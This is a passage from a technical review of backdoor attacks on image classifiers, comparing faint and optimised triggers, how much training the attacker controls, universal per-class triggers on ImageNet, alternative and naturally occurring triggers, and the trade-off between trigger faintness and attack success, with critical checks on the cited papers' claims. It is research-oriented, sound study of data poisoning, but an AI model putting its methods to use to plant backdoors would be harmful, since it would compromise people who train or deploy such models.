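The team also repeated Nguyen and Tran's human test with 40 people. The participants mistook 60.8% of the triggered images for clean ones and 40.0% of the clean images for triggered ones. They therefore called about 60% of the images clean whether or not the trigger was there, as one would expect if they could not see it. The figures for older triggers in the same comparison are identical to those in the original test, so they apparently come from different participants. This matters little here, since the chance level is the same for everyone.

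Rounding pixel values to whole numbers can erase changes this small. The experiments used a limit of 0.005, or at most 1.3 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Doan and colleagues add that performance hardly differed for limits between 0.001 and 0.1. But a limit of 0.001 allows only about a quarter of a step, which rounding would erase. The claim can hold at the lower end of the range only if the classifier received the unrounded output of g, which an ordinary image file would not preserve.

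Zhong, Qian and Zhang designed a trigger that leaves each pixel value unchanged or moves it by exactly one step. For each value, a neural network computes the probability of +1 and the probability of −1, each at most 0.5, and the change is drawn at random using those probabilities. If they are 0.010 and 0.005, the value stays the same 98.5% of the time. Random draws would normally prevent the optimiser from training this network, since a tiny change in a probability usually leaves the outcome the same. The team therefore trained another small network to approximate the draw with a smooth function.

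The objective penalises both the number of changed values and failure to reach the target class. It also has a term that makes triggered images resemble the target class in the network's internal features. Several papers discussed here report that their triggers escape existing detectors, but these results hold only for the detectors and settings each team tried.

| | German traffic signs | Celebrity faces |
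|---|---|---|
| Pixel values changed, out of 49,152 | 0.73% (about 360) | 2.13% (about 1,050) |
| PSNR (calculated from the share changed) | 69.5 dB | 64.8 dB |
| ASR | 99.87% | 99.96% |
| Clean accuracy | 97.61% | 79.17% |
| Clean accuracy of an ordinary network | 98.06% | 79.70% |

According to the paper's abstract, the trigger changes less than 1% of the pixels. This is true of the traffic signs but not of the faces. Even so, nobody could see 1,050 one-step changes scattered over a photograph.

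A network can compare each pixel value with its neighbours, which makes 360 such changes easier to recognise. If the difference between neighbours typically varies by only 3 steps, a detector that knew the pattern in advance would have a signal-to-noise ratio of 6.3 and would very rarely be wrong. If pixel values instead varied independently with a standard deviation of 50, the ratio would be only 0.38 and the detector would be wrong 42% of the time. The trigger has to lie in directions where ordinary images hardly vary, and an optimiser can find these directions. Many of the traffic-sign photographs are smaller than 128 pixels across, and enlarging them makes them unusually smooth, which may be why the signs needed fewer changes than the faces.

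Nearly half of the pixel values changed when there was no penalty on the number of changes. When the penalty was too heavy, training failed on the triggered images. So there was a limit to how few pixel values the trigger could change, even though the team controlled both the trigger and the training.

### How much of the training the attacker controls

A trigger that works only if the attacker trains the network is no threat to someone who downloads pictures and trains a network at home. The designs make quite different assumptions about this:

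| Design | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|
| Stripes; colour-weighted triggers of Wu, Sun and colleagues | Some training images, with correct labels |
| Blending; FTrojan; ISSBA | Some training images and their labels |
| Dispersed pattern | The whole training process, though the trigger itself only needs images and labels |
| Both designs of Li and colleagues | The retraining of an existing network |
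| Zhong, Qian and Zhang | The training process, but not the network's architecture |
| WaNet; BppAttack; LIRA | The whole training process |

The smallest changes and the highest success rates come mostly from attackers who control the training. LIRA's 100% success rate applies to a finished model that a dishonest contractor delivers to a customer. It is weak evidence of what would happen if someone slipped LIRA's images into a public dataset, because the victim's network would start from different weights and would not adapt to g step by step. An attack with an ASR of 60% or 70% that uses correct labels and ordinary training may be more worrying for anyone who collects pictures from the internet.

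Li and colleagues show that their steganographic design needs pictures from the original training set or similar ones. The optimised design can work without the original training set, because the trained network already contains the information the optimiser needs.

### What optimisation adds to a simple faint pattern

Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) made the most direct comparison of simple and optimised triggers in *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*. Their simple trigger is a regular grid that brightens one pixel in every 2 by 2 square by 10 steps. Their optimised trigger starts from a universal adversarial perturbation. For one class of images at a time, an algorithm builds up a single pattern that pushes those images towards the target class in a substitute network, without changing any pixel value by more than 10 steps. The pattern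 doesn't have to cause misclassification by itself, because training on poisoned images is meant to teach the network to associate it with the target class.

Both triggers were tested on German traffic signs, using a network trained from scratch with 1.7% to 4.7% of the images poisoned. The attack success rate (ASR) was averaged over five pairs of classes. The attacker either took the images to poison from the training set or had to use a separate, smaller collection.

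| Poisoned images | Grid, training pictures | Optimised, training pictures | Grid, separate pictures | Optimised, separate pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88.2% | 97.6% | 50.9% | 91.6% |
| 8,000 | 93.2% | 97.2% | 54.5% | 89.1% |
| 6,000 | 62.9% | 96.6% | 48.0% | 90.6% |
| 4,000 | 72.1% | 94.8% | 22.0% | 88.1% |

Optimisation helped in every case, most when the attacker had few poisoned images and little variety among them. Liao and colleagues suggest that the network tended to memorise individual pictures with the grid instead of learning the grid. The network already responded to the optimised pattern, so it needed fewer examples. The exact gaps are less certain because the grid's ASR fluctuates. With pictures from the training set, for example, it was higher with 4,000 poisoned images than with 6,000.

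Both triggers change each pixel by at most 10 steps, but their mean squared errors can differ. The grid alters a quarter of the pixels, which gives an error of 25, while the optimised pattern can alter all of them, which gives an error of up to 100. When the team updated an existing network instead of training a new one, an optimised pattern limited to 6 steps did about as well as the 10-step grid, but its mean squared error could still be as high as 36. On this evidence, optimisation allows a smaller maximum change for the same ASR, but it may not give a higher PSNR.

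On easier tasks, the optimised pattern had almost no room to improve on the grid. For one pair of CIFAR-10 classes, both triggers had an ASR above 98%. On MNIST, a grid of a single step came close to 100% with ten poisoned images, so the team did not test the optimised pattern.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. On CIFAR-10, they trained a network to recognise a random pattern of 5 steps, which had an ASR of 93.8%. They tested two optimised perturbations, limited to 8 and 10 steps, on networks without a backdoor, and these had ASRs of only 76.5% and 63.3%. The comparison shows that training a network to recognise a meaningless pattern can work better than searching a network without a backdoor for a weakness, but not how the optimised patterns would have done with the same training.

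A random pattern can also be very faint. With changes of a single step, the dispersed trigger had an ASR of 92.5% on CIFAR-10 when 5% of the training images were poisoned. Zhong, Qian and Zhang reached 99.9% with one-step changes. They altered fewer than 1% of the values on the traffic signs, whereas the random pattern covers most of the image. The datasets, image sizes and training procedures differ, so we can't tell from the papers how much of this advantage comes from the optimised pattern and how much from controlling the training.

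## How triggers are kept distinct from one another and from ordinary images

A backdoor works as intended only if the model responds to its trigger and to little else. The model can confuse a trigger with ordinary image content, another trigger, or an altered copy of the same trigger, and each kind of error has to be measured separately.

| The trigger should be distinct from | What happens otherwise | Measurement |
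|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | Unaltered images activate the backdoor by accident | How many unaltered images of other classes the model assigns to the target class, compared with a model without the backdoor |
| Other triggers in the same model | One trigger calls up another trigger's class | For each trigger, the share of images that go to its own class and to each of the others |
| Near copies of itself | Altered or borrowed versions also work | ASR with a trigger that is blurred, shifted, weakened or taken from another image |

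How closely an image should have to match the trigger depends on the backdoor owner's purpose. An owner who expects a camera to photograph the trigger wants imperfect copies to work, but one who wants sole use of the backdoor wants them to fail.

Clean accuracy is a poor test for accidental activation. If 20 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images activate a backdoor by chance and would otherwise have been classified correctly, clean accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, which retraining the same network could also cause. The change is easier to notice in the number of images misclassified as the target class, which would rise from about 63 to 83 in a network with 93.65% accuracy.

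Natural-looking triggers are more likely to appear by chance in ordinary images than the bright corner pixel that Gu and colleagues used on MNIST. Wang, Chen and colleagues added a red flower to photographs of dogs. The flower looks plausible because real photographs of dogs sometimes contain red flowers, but a network trained to respond to it may misclassify some of those real photographs too. Ordinary photographs are very unlikely to contain a particular random pattern of tiny increases and decreases in pixel values, especially one that lies in a low-variance direction.

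### How many random patterns fit side by side

The correlation between two patterns a and b of +1s and −1s over the same d pixel values is the sum of the products aᵢbᵢ, divided by d. It is 1 if the patterns are identical, −1 if they are opposites and 0 if they agree in exactly half the places. For two random patterns, each product is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the correlation averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the standard deviation is 0.018. Two patterns with this correlation agree in about 1,564 places and disagree in about 1,508.

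A set of 1,000 random patterns contains 499,500 pairs, and the largest correlation in any pair is about 0.09, nearly five standard deviations from zero. Even the two patterns in that pair agree in only about 55% of places. At most 3,072 patterns can all have a correlation of exactly zero with one another, but far more are possible if the designer allows small correlations.

A detector adds up an image's pixel values using the signs of its own pattern. If its trigger shifts each value by 2 steps, the total rises by 2 × 3,072 = 6,144. Another trigger of the same strength typically changes the total by 111, and by about 550 in the worst of the 499,500 pairs of triggers. The total varies more from one picture to the next, by about 2,770 if pixel values vary independently with a standard deviation of 50.

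Identifying which of 1,000 triggers an image carries requires that trigger's detector to score higher than the other 999. Under the same assumptions, this happens for about 17% of CIFAR-sized images with 2-step triggers and about 87% with 4-step triggers. On a 224 by 224 colour image, 2 steps are enough practically every time. Many faint patterns can therefore coexist in principle, and distinguishing them from the picture, rather than from each other, is the main obstacle.

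Fewer coarse patterns can be kept distinct from one another. The dispersed trigger of Wang, Zhao and colleagues contains only about 73 independent signs on CIFAR-10, so two such patterns have a typical correlation of 0.12. Among 1,000 of them, the largest correlation between any two would exceed 0.5.

A network can confuse two triggers even when their pixel values have a low correlation. Suppose one trigger consists of vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately +4 and −4, and the other consists of similar horizontal stripes. Their correlation is exactly zero, but a pooling layer that averages each 2 by 2 block erases both, so later layers cannot tell either trigger from the other or from an unaltered image. A filter that responds to any fine grain detects both triggers but reacts to them in the same way.

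Abad and colleagues write that a trigger with a unique pixel pattern does not necessarily produce unique features in the network. In their experiments, an 18-layer residual network reduces each image to 512 features before the final layer, so many different pixel patterns must produce nearly the same features. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, therefore measure separation inside the network. They divide a trigger's average advantage for its own class by how much that advantage varies across the other classes.

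### Triggers built from class features

In a model with 1,000 triggers, one for each class, the triggers could be unrelated random patterns. But backdoors aimed at a single class often need hundreds of poisoned images, and doing the same for every class in ImageNet would mean altering more than a tenth of the dataset. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, reduced this number by giving similar classes similar triggers. Their design has four steps:

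1. They run labelled images through a surrogate model, a public network that stands in for the one the victim will train, and record its internal features.
2. They compress the features to 30 numbers per image with linear discriminant analysis, which looks for combinations of features that differ a lot between classes and little within them.
3. They average these numbers over each class and compare the result with the average of all the classes. A number above the overall average becomes a 1 and any other becomes a 0, which gives each class a code of 30 bits.
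4. They draw the code as a pattern, either a black-and-white grid in the corner or rectangles of two colours blended over the whole picture.

With codes of only five bits, a husky might be 10110, a wolf 10111 and a teapot 01001. When the network trains on a picture stamped with the husky's code and labelled "husky", it also learns about four of the wolf's five bits. It learns about the teapot's code only by contrast.

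Schneider and colleagues compared these triggers with a random grid of coloured squares for each class. They trained an 18-layer residual network on ImageNet and averaged the attack success rate over all 1,000 classes, so random guessing would give 0.1%.

| Poisoned images | Coded patch | Random patch | Coded blend | Random blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (0.16%) | 80.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
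| 5,000 (0.39%) | 95.5% | 2.1% | 74.9% | 0.1% |
| 8,000 (0.62%) | 95.7% | 100% | 92.9% | 0.1% |

Two poisoned images per class were enough for the coded patch to work four times out of five. Accuracy on clean images was between 68.5% and 69.8% in all of these runs, compared with 68.5% for a network without a backdoor.

With eight images per class, however, the random patch did better than the coded one. Related triggers need fewer examples each than unrelated ones, but they are easier to confuse once the network has learned them. Because the codes follow the features of the classes, similar classes can receive the same code, even though 30 bits allow about a billion codes and 1,000 drawn at random would almost certainly all differ. Schneider and colleagues attribute the missing few per cent to classes that 30 bits cannot separate. This would explain why, with 5,000 poisoned images, the median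 class had an ASR of 100% and the worst had 0%, since the network can answer with only one class when two share a trigger. A longer code would separate more classes, but Schneider and colleagues expect that it would also require more poisoned images.

The network learned the coded triggers gradually throughout training, but learned the random ones only after about 70 passes through the data, when it had begun to memorise individual training images. If training stopped earlier, the random triggers hardly worked.

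The difference between coded and random patches grew when the number of classes rose from 2,000 to 4,000. With 12,000 poisoned images, both kinds of patch had an attack success rate above 99% on 2,000 classes. On 4,000 classes, the coded patch had 91.8% and the random one 0.03%, no better than guessing. Schneider and colleagues speak of controlling models with up to 6,000 classes, but at that size the coded patch's success rate fell to 47.3%.

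To test directly whether poisoning some classes makes the attack more successful on others, they poisoned a single image in each of 100 classes and varied the number of poisoned images in the other 900. As that number grew, the attack success rate on the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to over 70%, but it did not rise with random triggers. They then kept the total at 4,600 poisoned images but spread the others over 100 classes instead of 900. The success rate on the first 100 classes was 67.7%, compared with 72.8% when the others were spread over 900. The number of examples of the code therefore seems to matter more than the number of classes they come from.

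These experiments do not show how much of the benefit comes from similarity between classes. The coded patches all combine the same black and white squares, while each random patch has its own colours, so the network may learn the coded patches more easily just because they share a small set of parts. Shuffling the codes among the classes would have tested this, since the code for a husky would then overlap as much with the code for a teapot as with the code for a wolf. All of these triggers were also plainly visible.

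### A trigger that works on only one image

A trigger can also be made to work on only one image. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), Nguyen and Tran trained a small network to compute a separate pattern for each image. Their cross-trigger test adds the pattern computed for one image to a different image. The classifier should then output the second image's true class.

The classifier was trained on three kinds of example: clean images with their true labels, images carrying their own trigger with the target label, and images carrying another image's trigger with their true labels. A further term in the loss penalised the pattern generator, g, for producing similar patterns for different images.

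| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.5% | 94.7% | 99.3% |
| ASR with the image's own trigger | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy with another image's trigger | 95.3% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Triggers made for other images mostly failed to change the classifier's output, even on test images that were not used in training. They still lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6.5 percentage points. This figure does not show whether the classifier assigned the extra misclassified images to the target class or made errors because the pattern covered part of the object.

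When Nguyen and Tran left out the examples with borrowed triggers, cross-trigger accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 10%. A classifier that assigned every image to the target class would score the same, because a tenth of the test images belong to that class. So one image's trigger worked on practically any other, even though g still computed a different pattern for each image. The network had to learn from examples to tell the triggers apart.

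The same backdoor still worked after strong smoothing, which cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.7% to 35.2% but left the ASR above 99%. The high ASR alone does not prove this, because the network might have assigned most blurred pictures to the target class even without a trigger. Nguyen and Tran also trained a version in which the trigger calls up the class after the true one, so the network has to recognise both the object and the trigger. After the same smoothing, this version classified 34.8% of clean images correctly and gave the planted answer for 35.3% of triggered ones. The second figure would have been much lower if smoothing had hidden the trigger. The backdoor therefore responded to a heavily blurred copy of the right trigger but not to a sharp trigger from another picture, so the size of the pixel difference is a poor guide to whether a trigger will work.

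### Other patterns that work on a backdoored model

Training can teach a network to reject wrong patterns only if the training set contains examples of them, and Abad and colleagues argue that many other wrong patterns will still activate the backdoor. They compare a backdoored network to a hash function, which turns inputs of any length into short outputs of fixed length, so some different inputs must share an output. Cryptographers design hash functions so that nobody can find these collisions in practice, but backdoor training provides no such protection.

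The backdoor direction d is the difference between the average features of clean images and those of the same images with the trigger, scaled to length 1. In a test on 100 CIFAR-10 images, the features were moved step by step along d while the pixels stayed the same. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the distance that the real trigger moves the features, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

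They then search for a new pattern for each image x by maximising −L(f(x), t) + β⟨φ(x), d⟩, where L is the classification loss, t is the target class and φ(x) is the image's features. The second term increases as the features move further along d, and β sets its weight. For comparison, they run a plain search that uses only the first term. The table gives the success rates of both searches on 18-layer residual networks when each search could change each pixel value by up to 32 steps.

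| Planted trigger | Patch | Blended pattern | Warp | Input-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original trigger | 97.3% | 84.0% | 60.3% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-10, guided search | 99.8% | 99.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, plain search | 99.9% | 99.7% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, original trigger | 99.6% | 88.0% | 86.8% | 96.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, guided search | 89.5% | 97.5% | 96.3% | 63.4% |
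| Tiny ImageNet, plain search | 93.2% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 68.8% |

After repair methods cut the original triggers' attack success rate to 8–21% on CIFAR-10, the guided search still succeeded on 63–87% of images. Abad and colleagues conclude that removing one trigger leaves the backdoor in place.

The success rates alone do not support this conclusion, because a search of this kind can also make an untampered network output a chosen class. Abad and colleagues found that the original triggers worked no better than chance on clean networks, but they did not run either search on those networks. The plain search also did at least as well as the guided one in every column. The guided patterns follow the backdoor direction more closely, but the guided search is designed to favour patterns that do. Since moving along d raises the target class's score, almost any pattern that succeeds in producing that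 class is likely to follow d to some extent.

Abad and colleagues say in their abstract that they prove alternative triggers are inevitable, but the argument in the text is closer to an explanation than a proof. They assume, for example, that the trigger moves most images' features in roughly the same direction, and that the remaining influences on the target class's score are small. They also compute a new pattern for each image, so the patterns are closer to adversarial perturbations than to a reusable trigger. They leave the search for a single pattern that works on many images to future work.

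Searches that accepted any wrong class seldom ended in the target class. For the warp on CIFAR-10, they did so for only 1% of images. The backdoor's region of feature space therefore does not seem to lie close to most ordinary images, which would make accidental activation less likely, although a search aimed at the target class can reach it.

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) provide better evidence for reusable alternative triggers in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, where they ran the missing control. They worked with visible patches and assumed that the person looking for a trigger has the finished network but knows neither the original trigger nor the training data. They computed large adversarial perturbations for a noise-resistant version of the network. In backdoored networks, these perturbations often contained conspicuous patches of colour.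 A person chose one, and the researchers pasted it onto other images.

The best patch found in this way had an ASR of 89.2% on a network with five ImageNet classes, compared with 72.6% for the original trigger. In a separate study, people with basic knowledge of machine learning made patches for a public collection of clean and backdoored networks. Their patches worked on 97% of images in the backdoored networks and 6% in the clean ones, so poisoning had evidently made the backdoored networks respond to more than the planted pattern.

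Many of the new patches shared colours with the original trigger, so the networks may have learned its colour more than its exact arrangement. Colour can't be the whole explanation, because Sun and colleagues also found two noisy patches that looked quite different from a black-and-white trigger and had higher attack success rates (88.6% and 83.0%, compared with 75.8% for the trigger). But for two of the three poisoning methods they tried on ImageNet, they retrained only the last layer of an existing network. The network could not develop new features for the trigger and had to use ones that other patterns also activate, which may have made alternative triggers more common than they would be after full training.

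### Triggers that nobody planted

Untampered networks also respond to trigger-like patterns. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 networks that others had trained in the ordinary way, for images, text and other data. They looked for counterparts of 20 published backdoors and found 315, with at least one in every network. A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, covering 0.9% of the picture, made one image classifier assign 93.8% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to a single class.

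Under one definition, a model has a backdoor if it classifies ordinary images well and one fixed transformation sends most images of the victim class to the target class, while people still recognise the original object. This applies whether or not anyone planted the backdoor. The definition allows changes that people can notice, so it covers patches and colour filters as well as the faint noise of a universal adversarial perturbation.

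The searches also found a pattern that none of the 20 published backdoors used. It consists mostly of high-frequency waves and looks a little like raindrops on the picture. Across 20 networks, versions of it made the networks assign an average of 89.4% of images to one chosen class. Tao and colleagues attribute such weaknesses mainly to the composition of the training data, and to a lesser extent to the network's architecture and training procedure.

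They also argue that ordinary networks can be more vulnerable than backdoored ones, because the natural patch covered 0.9% of the picture and a planted patch covered 4.6%. This comparison is not quite fair, because an optimiser searched for a small natural patch, whereas the attacker simply chose the size of the planted one, and a smaller one might have worked too. Someone also had to search for each of the 315 natural triggers, and an ordinary photograph is unlikely to contain one by chance.

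This is compatible with Sun and colleagues' finding that alternative patches hardly worked on clean networks, because the two studies searched differently. Tao and colleagues optimised each pattern until it worked on many images, while Sun and colleagues' participants picked theirs out by eye. Clean networks can have triggers that a thorough search finds but a person looking at a few altered pictures misses. Finding a pattern that works therefore does not prove that someone planted a backdoor.

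Testing a pattern on a clean network helps to tell triggers from natural patterns, as it does from universal perturbations. *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (2021) describes a search for small patterns that make a network output a given class. On CIFAR-10, patterns found in a clean 50-layer residual network also worked on a backdoored one, but those found in the backdoored network did not work on the clean one. Natural patterns don't always transfer between clean networks, however, so it is safer to test on several clean networks.

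## What is lost when a trigger is made fainter

A fainter trigger usually works less often. To measure how much less, researchers have to keep the poisoning rate, network, dataset and training procedure the same. In the theory of Wang, Xian and colleagues, success depends jointly on the poisoning rate, the trigger's size and direction, and how ordinary images vary. If two of these change at once, researchers can't tell which one changed the attack success rate (ASR).

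A trigger also has two strengths, one in the training images (a) and one in the test images (b). ASR depends on both. Clean accuracy depends only on a, because the images used to measure it don't contain the trigger. Three different experiments can therefore claim to show the effect of strength:

| What changes | What stays fixed | What the experiment measures |
|---|---|---|
| a and b, always equal | Nothing else about the trigger | How reliable the trigger is at each level of faintness |
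| b only | One finished network | How well an existing backdoor responds to a weakened trigger |
| a only | b | Which training trigger makes the network most sensitive to a given test trigger |

Changing b, the strength of the trigger at test time, requires only one network. *A4O* (2025) describes a test that divides this strength by larger and larger factors. For a blended pattern, strength means the blending ratio, and for a warp it means the grid size and the amount of displacement. The test is useful for studying triggers that are weakened before they reach the network, for instance by compression. But it can underestimate how well faint triggers work, because a network trained on the fainter version might have learned to recognise it.

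The strict trade-off is the one where the trigger is equally strong in training images (a) and test images (b). An attack can seem to avoid it by poisoning more images, controlling the training, or making b larger than a. Each of these can raise the attack success rate (ASR) without making the trigger more visible in the training images.

### A trade-off curve on ImageNet

IU, which Lin and colleagues published in March 2026, comes close to the strict experiment. It builds on Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum's universal backdoor, which has a separate trigger for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but replaces their visible patterns with noise. A graph convolutional network, which passes information between linked items, computes the noise for all classes together. Links connect classes with similar codes, so similar classes receive related patterns.

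This network has two training losses. One is max(0, p − PSNR), where p is a chosen threshold in decibels. If p is 30, a trigger with a PSNR of 27 has a loss of 3, while triggers at 30 and 35 both have a loss of 0. Making a trigger fainter than the threshold doesn't reduce this loss any further, so the optimiser tends to make triggers about as visible as the threshold allows. For thresholds of 26, 28, 30, 32 and 34 decibels, the finished triggers had PSNRs of 26.4, 28.7, 30.0, 32.4 and 34.1.

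The other loss penalises triggers that fail to produce the target class. A network that someone else trained on clean images classifies the triggered picture, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the target class. A probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6, and one of 90% gives a loss of 0.1. The optimiser minimises a weighted sum of the two losses.

A PSNR in decibels is easier to picture when converted to a root-mean-square (RMS) change, which is 255/10^(PSNR/20) grey levels. The table shows results for an 18-layer residual network trained with eight poisoned images per class, or 0.62% of the training set. "Unlinked" triggers come from the same procedure without links between classes.

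| Trigger | RMS change | ASR | ASR, unlinked | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible baseline, 19.3 dB | 27.6 | 92.9% | – | 0.824 | 0.297 |
| IU, 26 dB | 12.8 | 93.1% | 83.9% | 0.694 | 0.414 |
| IU, 28 dB | 10.2 | 92.0% | 62.6% | 0.785 | 0.319 |
| IU, 30 dB | 8.1 | 91.3% | 15.1% | 0.895 | 0.280 |
| IU, 32 dB | 6.4 | 83.4% | 1.7% | 0.897 | 0.235 |
| IU, 34 dB | 5.1 | 82.0% | 1.1% | 0.906 | 0.191 |

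(The paper labels the ASR figures for IU "0.062%", presumably a misprint, since the same 91.3% appears elsewhere at 0.62%.)

Weakening the trigger from 26 to 30 decibels cuts the RMS change by more than a third and lowers ASR by less than 2 points. Weakening it from 30 to 34 decibels cuts the RMS change by the same proportion but lowers ASR by 9 points, raising the share of failures from 8.7% to 18.0%. The small differences among the stronger triggers may be chance, because the paper gives ASRs of 91.3%, 92.7% and 93.8% in different places for what appears to be the same 30-decibel setting. Clean accuracy stayed between 69.6% and 69.8% at every strength, compared with 69.7% for a network without a backdoor.

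Without links, the same 8-decibel change cut the ASR from 83.9% to almost nothing, so how much the ASR drops with a fainter trigger depends heavily on the trigger's design. Eight faint examples per class may be too few to learn a thousand unrelated patterns, while related patterns let the examples for one class help with another. Too many links also did harm, as the ASR under a looser rule for joining classes fell from 82.9% at 26 decibels to 72.0% at 34.

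Triggers for different classes vary widely in reliability, which the averages don't show. In Lin and colleagues' breakdown for one network, 643 of the 1,000 triggers worked at least 95% of the time and 45 worked less than half the time. A fall in the average from 91% to 82% could mean that every trigger became slightly less reliable or that about a tenth of them stopped working. An attacker interested in one particular class would need to know which of these had happened.

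### What the number of poisoned images hides

With the threshold at its usual 30 decibels, Lin and colleagues varied the poisoning rate:

| Poisoned images per class | Visible baseline | IU, ResNet-18 | IU, ResNet-50 | IU, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (0.16%) | 0.4% | 72.0% | 79.4% | 5.1% |
| 5 (0.39%) | 74.9% | 85.8% | 90.7% | 57.7% |
| 8 (0.62%) | 92.9% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
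| 11 (0.86%) | 94.3% | 94.4% | – | – |

Raising the number of poisoned images from two to eight per class added about 22 points to the ASR on the smaller residual network, more than twice the drop between 30 and 34 decibels. Someone who made a trigger fainter and poisoned more images at the same time could easily report a higher ASR and conclude that faintness does not weaken the attack. The paper's abstract also obscures the effect of the poisoning rate. It reports an ASR of up to 91.3% at rates as low as 0.16%, but the results table gives 72.0% for that rate.

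IU also beat the much more visible baseline when there were few poisoned images. This is consistent with the trade-off, because the two designs differ in more than strength. IU's optimiser searched for patterns that push an ordinary network towards the target class, whereas the baseline's patterns were drawn from the class codes without such a search. Some of IU's attacks might therefore succeed even on an unpoisoned network. The patterns alone can't have done much on the vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another, since the ASR was only 5.1% with two poisoned images per class. Testing the patterns on unpoisoned residual networks would show how much they do alone there.

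IU did worse on CIFAR-10. Its attack success rate (ASR) was only 72.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.62%, even though that rate meant 31 poisoned images per class, almost four times as many as on ImageNet. Lin and colleagues explain that ten classes offer too few related patterns to reinforce one another. The small images may also matter, because they give the network fewer pixel values across which to add up a faint change.

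The paper's title calls these triggers imperceptible, which is doubtful. The 26- and 28-decibel versions change the image more than the visible baseline does, as measured by SSIM and LPIPS. Even the 34-decibel version has an RMS change of 5.1 steps, and most of Redgrave and Czajka's participants noticed adversarial noise of at most 4 steps on photographs of the same size. Noise patterns differ in visibility, so this comparison is only suggestive. But Lin and colleagues support their claim with image scores and enlarged examples, not a test on people.

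Their theory doesn't explain the loss either. They predict ASR from a trigger's separability, which is its average advantage divided by the variation in that advantage. If a fainter trigger halves every advantage, it halves both the average and the variation, so separability stays the same. The measured separability was slightly higher at 32 decibels (6.48) than at 28 (6.36), although the ASR was almost 9 points lower.

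The ratio leaves out the lead that the picture's own class already has. Suppose a trigger raises the score for "husky" by 5 relative to every other class. This is enough to overcome a lead of 3 for "teapot" in a picture of a teapot, but not a lead of 8. A fainter trigger adds less to the score, but the lead it has to overcome stays the same. With 1,000 classes, the paper's formula gives a guaranteed ASR above 99.99% for a separability of 6.19, but the measured ASR was 91.3%.

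### When a stronger training trigger works less well

Strengthening the training trigger can make a backdoor less reliable if the test trigger stays the same. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) prove this for a simple kind of classifier and observe it in a neural network in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. They consider an attacker who can alter training images freely but can make only small changes at test time, such as putting a small sticker on a stop sign.

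In their model, the images of two classes form Gaussian clouds of the same shape around opposite averages. The attacker takes some images from the negative class, adds a trigger of strength *a* and relabels them as positive. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixel values and labels an image positive if the sum is above zero. Its response to the trigger is how much adding the trigger at strength 1 to a test image raises this sum.

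If training minimises the squared difference between the sum and the correct label (+1 or −1), the response approaches

R(a) = Aa/(B + Ca²)

as the dataset and the images grow. A, B and C are positive numbers that depend on the data, the poisoning rate and the penalty that training puts on large weights. The response rises at first, peaks at a = √(B/C) and then falls. With A = B = 1 and C = 0.25, the peak is at a = 2:

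| Training strength a | Response to a test trigger of strength 1 | Response to a test trigger of strength a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 3.76 |

(These values show only the shape of the curve. In the actual formula, B is greater than 1 and A lies between C and 2C.)

The decline comes from how training sets the weights. Once a poisoned image has a sum close to +1, a larger weight on the trigger no longer reduces its loss. A training trigger of strength 8 reaches that sum with a small weight, so a test trigger of strength 1 then has little effect. A very weak training trigger, however, would need a huge weight to change the answer, and the penalty on large weights discourages that.

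The last column shows that the total response keeps rising when the training and test triggers are strengthened together, which fits the ordinary experience that stronger triggers work better. Strengthening the training trigger makes the attack less effective only when the test trigger cannot be strengthened to match.

The ASR depends on both the response and how far an ordinary negative image falls below zero. If the average negative image has a sum of −M and the sums have a standard deviation of σ, a test trigger of strength b succeeds with probability Φ((bR − M)/σ), where Φ is the share of a bell curve below the given number of standard deviations. With M and σ both at 0.5 and b at 1, training strengths of 1, 2 and 8 give ASRs of 73%, 84% and 48%. In reality, M also grows with training strength, which lowers the ASR further past the peak.

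The best training strength depends on the poisoning rate. C is roughly proportional to the share of poisoned images, so quadrupling that share halves the best strength. Above that strength, adding more poisoned images can slightly reduce the response. The theory also predicts that triggers work best in low-variance directions, as Wang, Xian and colleagues concluded.

### The cost in clean accuracy

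In the same model, clean accuracy rises with the strength of the training trigger. If the classifier can barely detect the trigger, the poisoned images are in effect mislabelled examples, such as airplanes labelled as cars, and they make it worse at recognizing airplanes. A strong trigger lets the classifier link the wrong labels to the trigger instead. An attacker who makes the training trigger too faint may therefore lose both attack success rate and clean accuracy.

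This effect depends on having limited data. With far more images than pixel values, the mislabelled examples mainly shrink the useful part of every sum without changing its sign. With less data, the weights also contain random errors, which don't shrink in the same way and so change more of the answers. Flynn and colleagues calculated that, for CIFAR-10 airplanes and cars, with 3,072 pixel values and about 9,600 training images, these errors accounted for about 20% of the variance in the classifier's sums, compared with less than 1% for the trigger.

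IU showed no such drawback, but fewer than 1% of its training images had wrong labels, and these were spread over 1,000 classes. Flynn and colleagues mislabelled 5% of the images, all of them airplanes.

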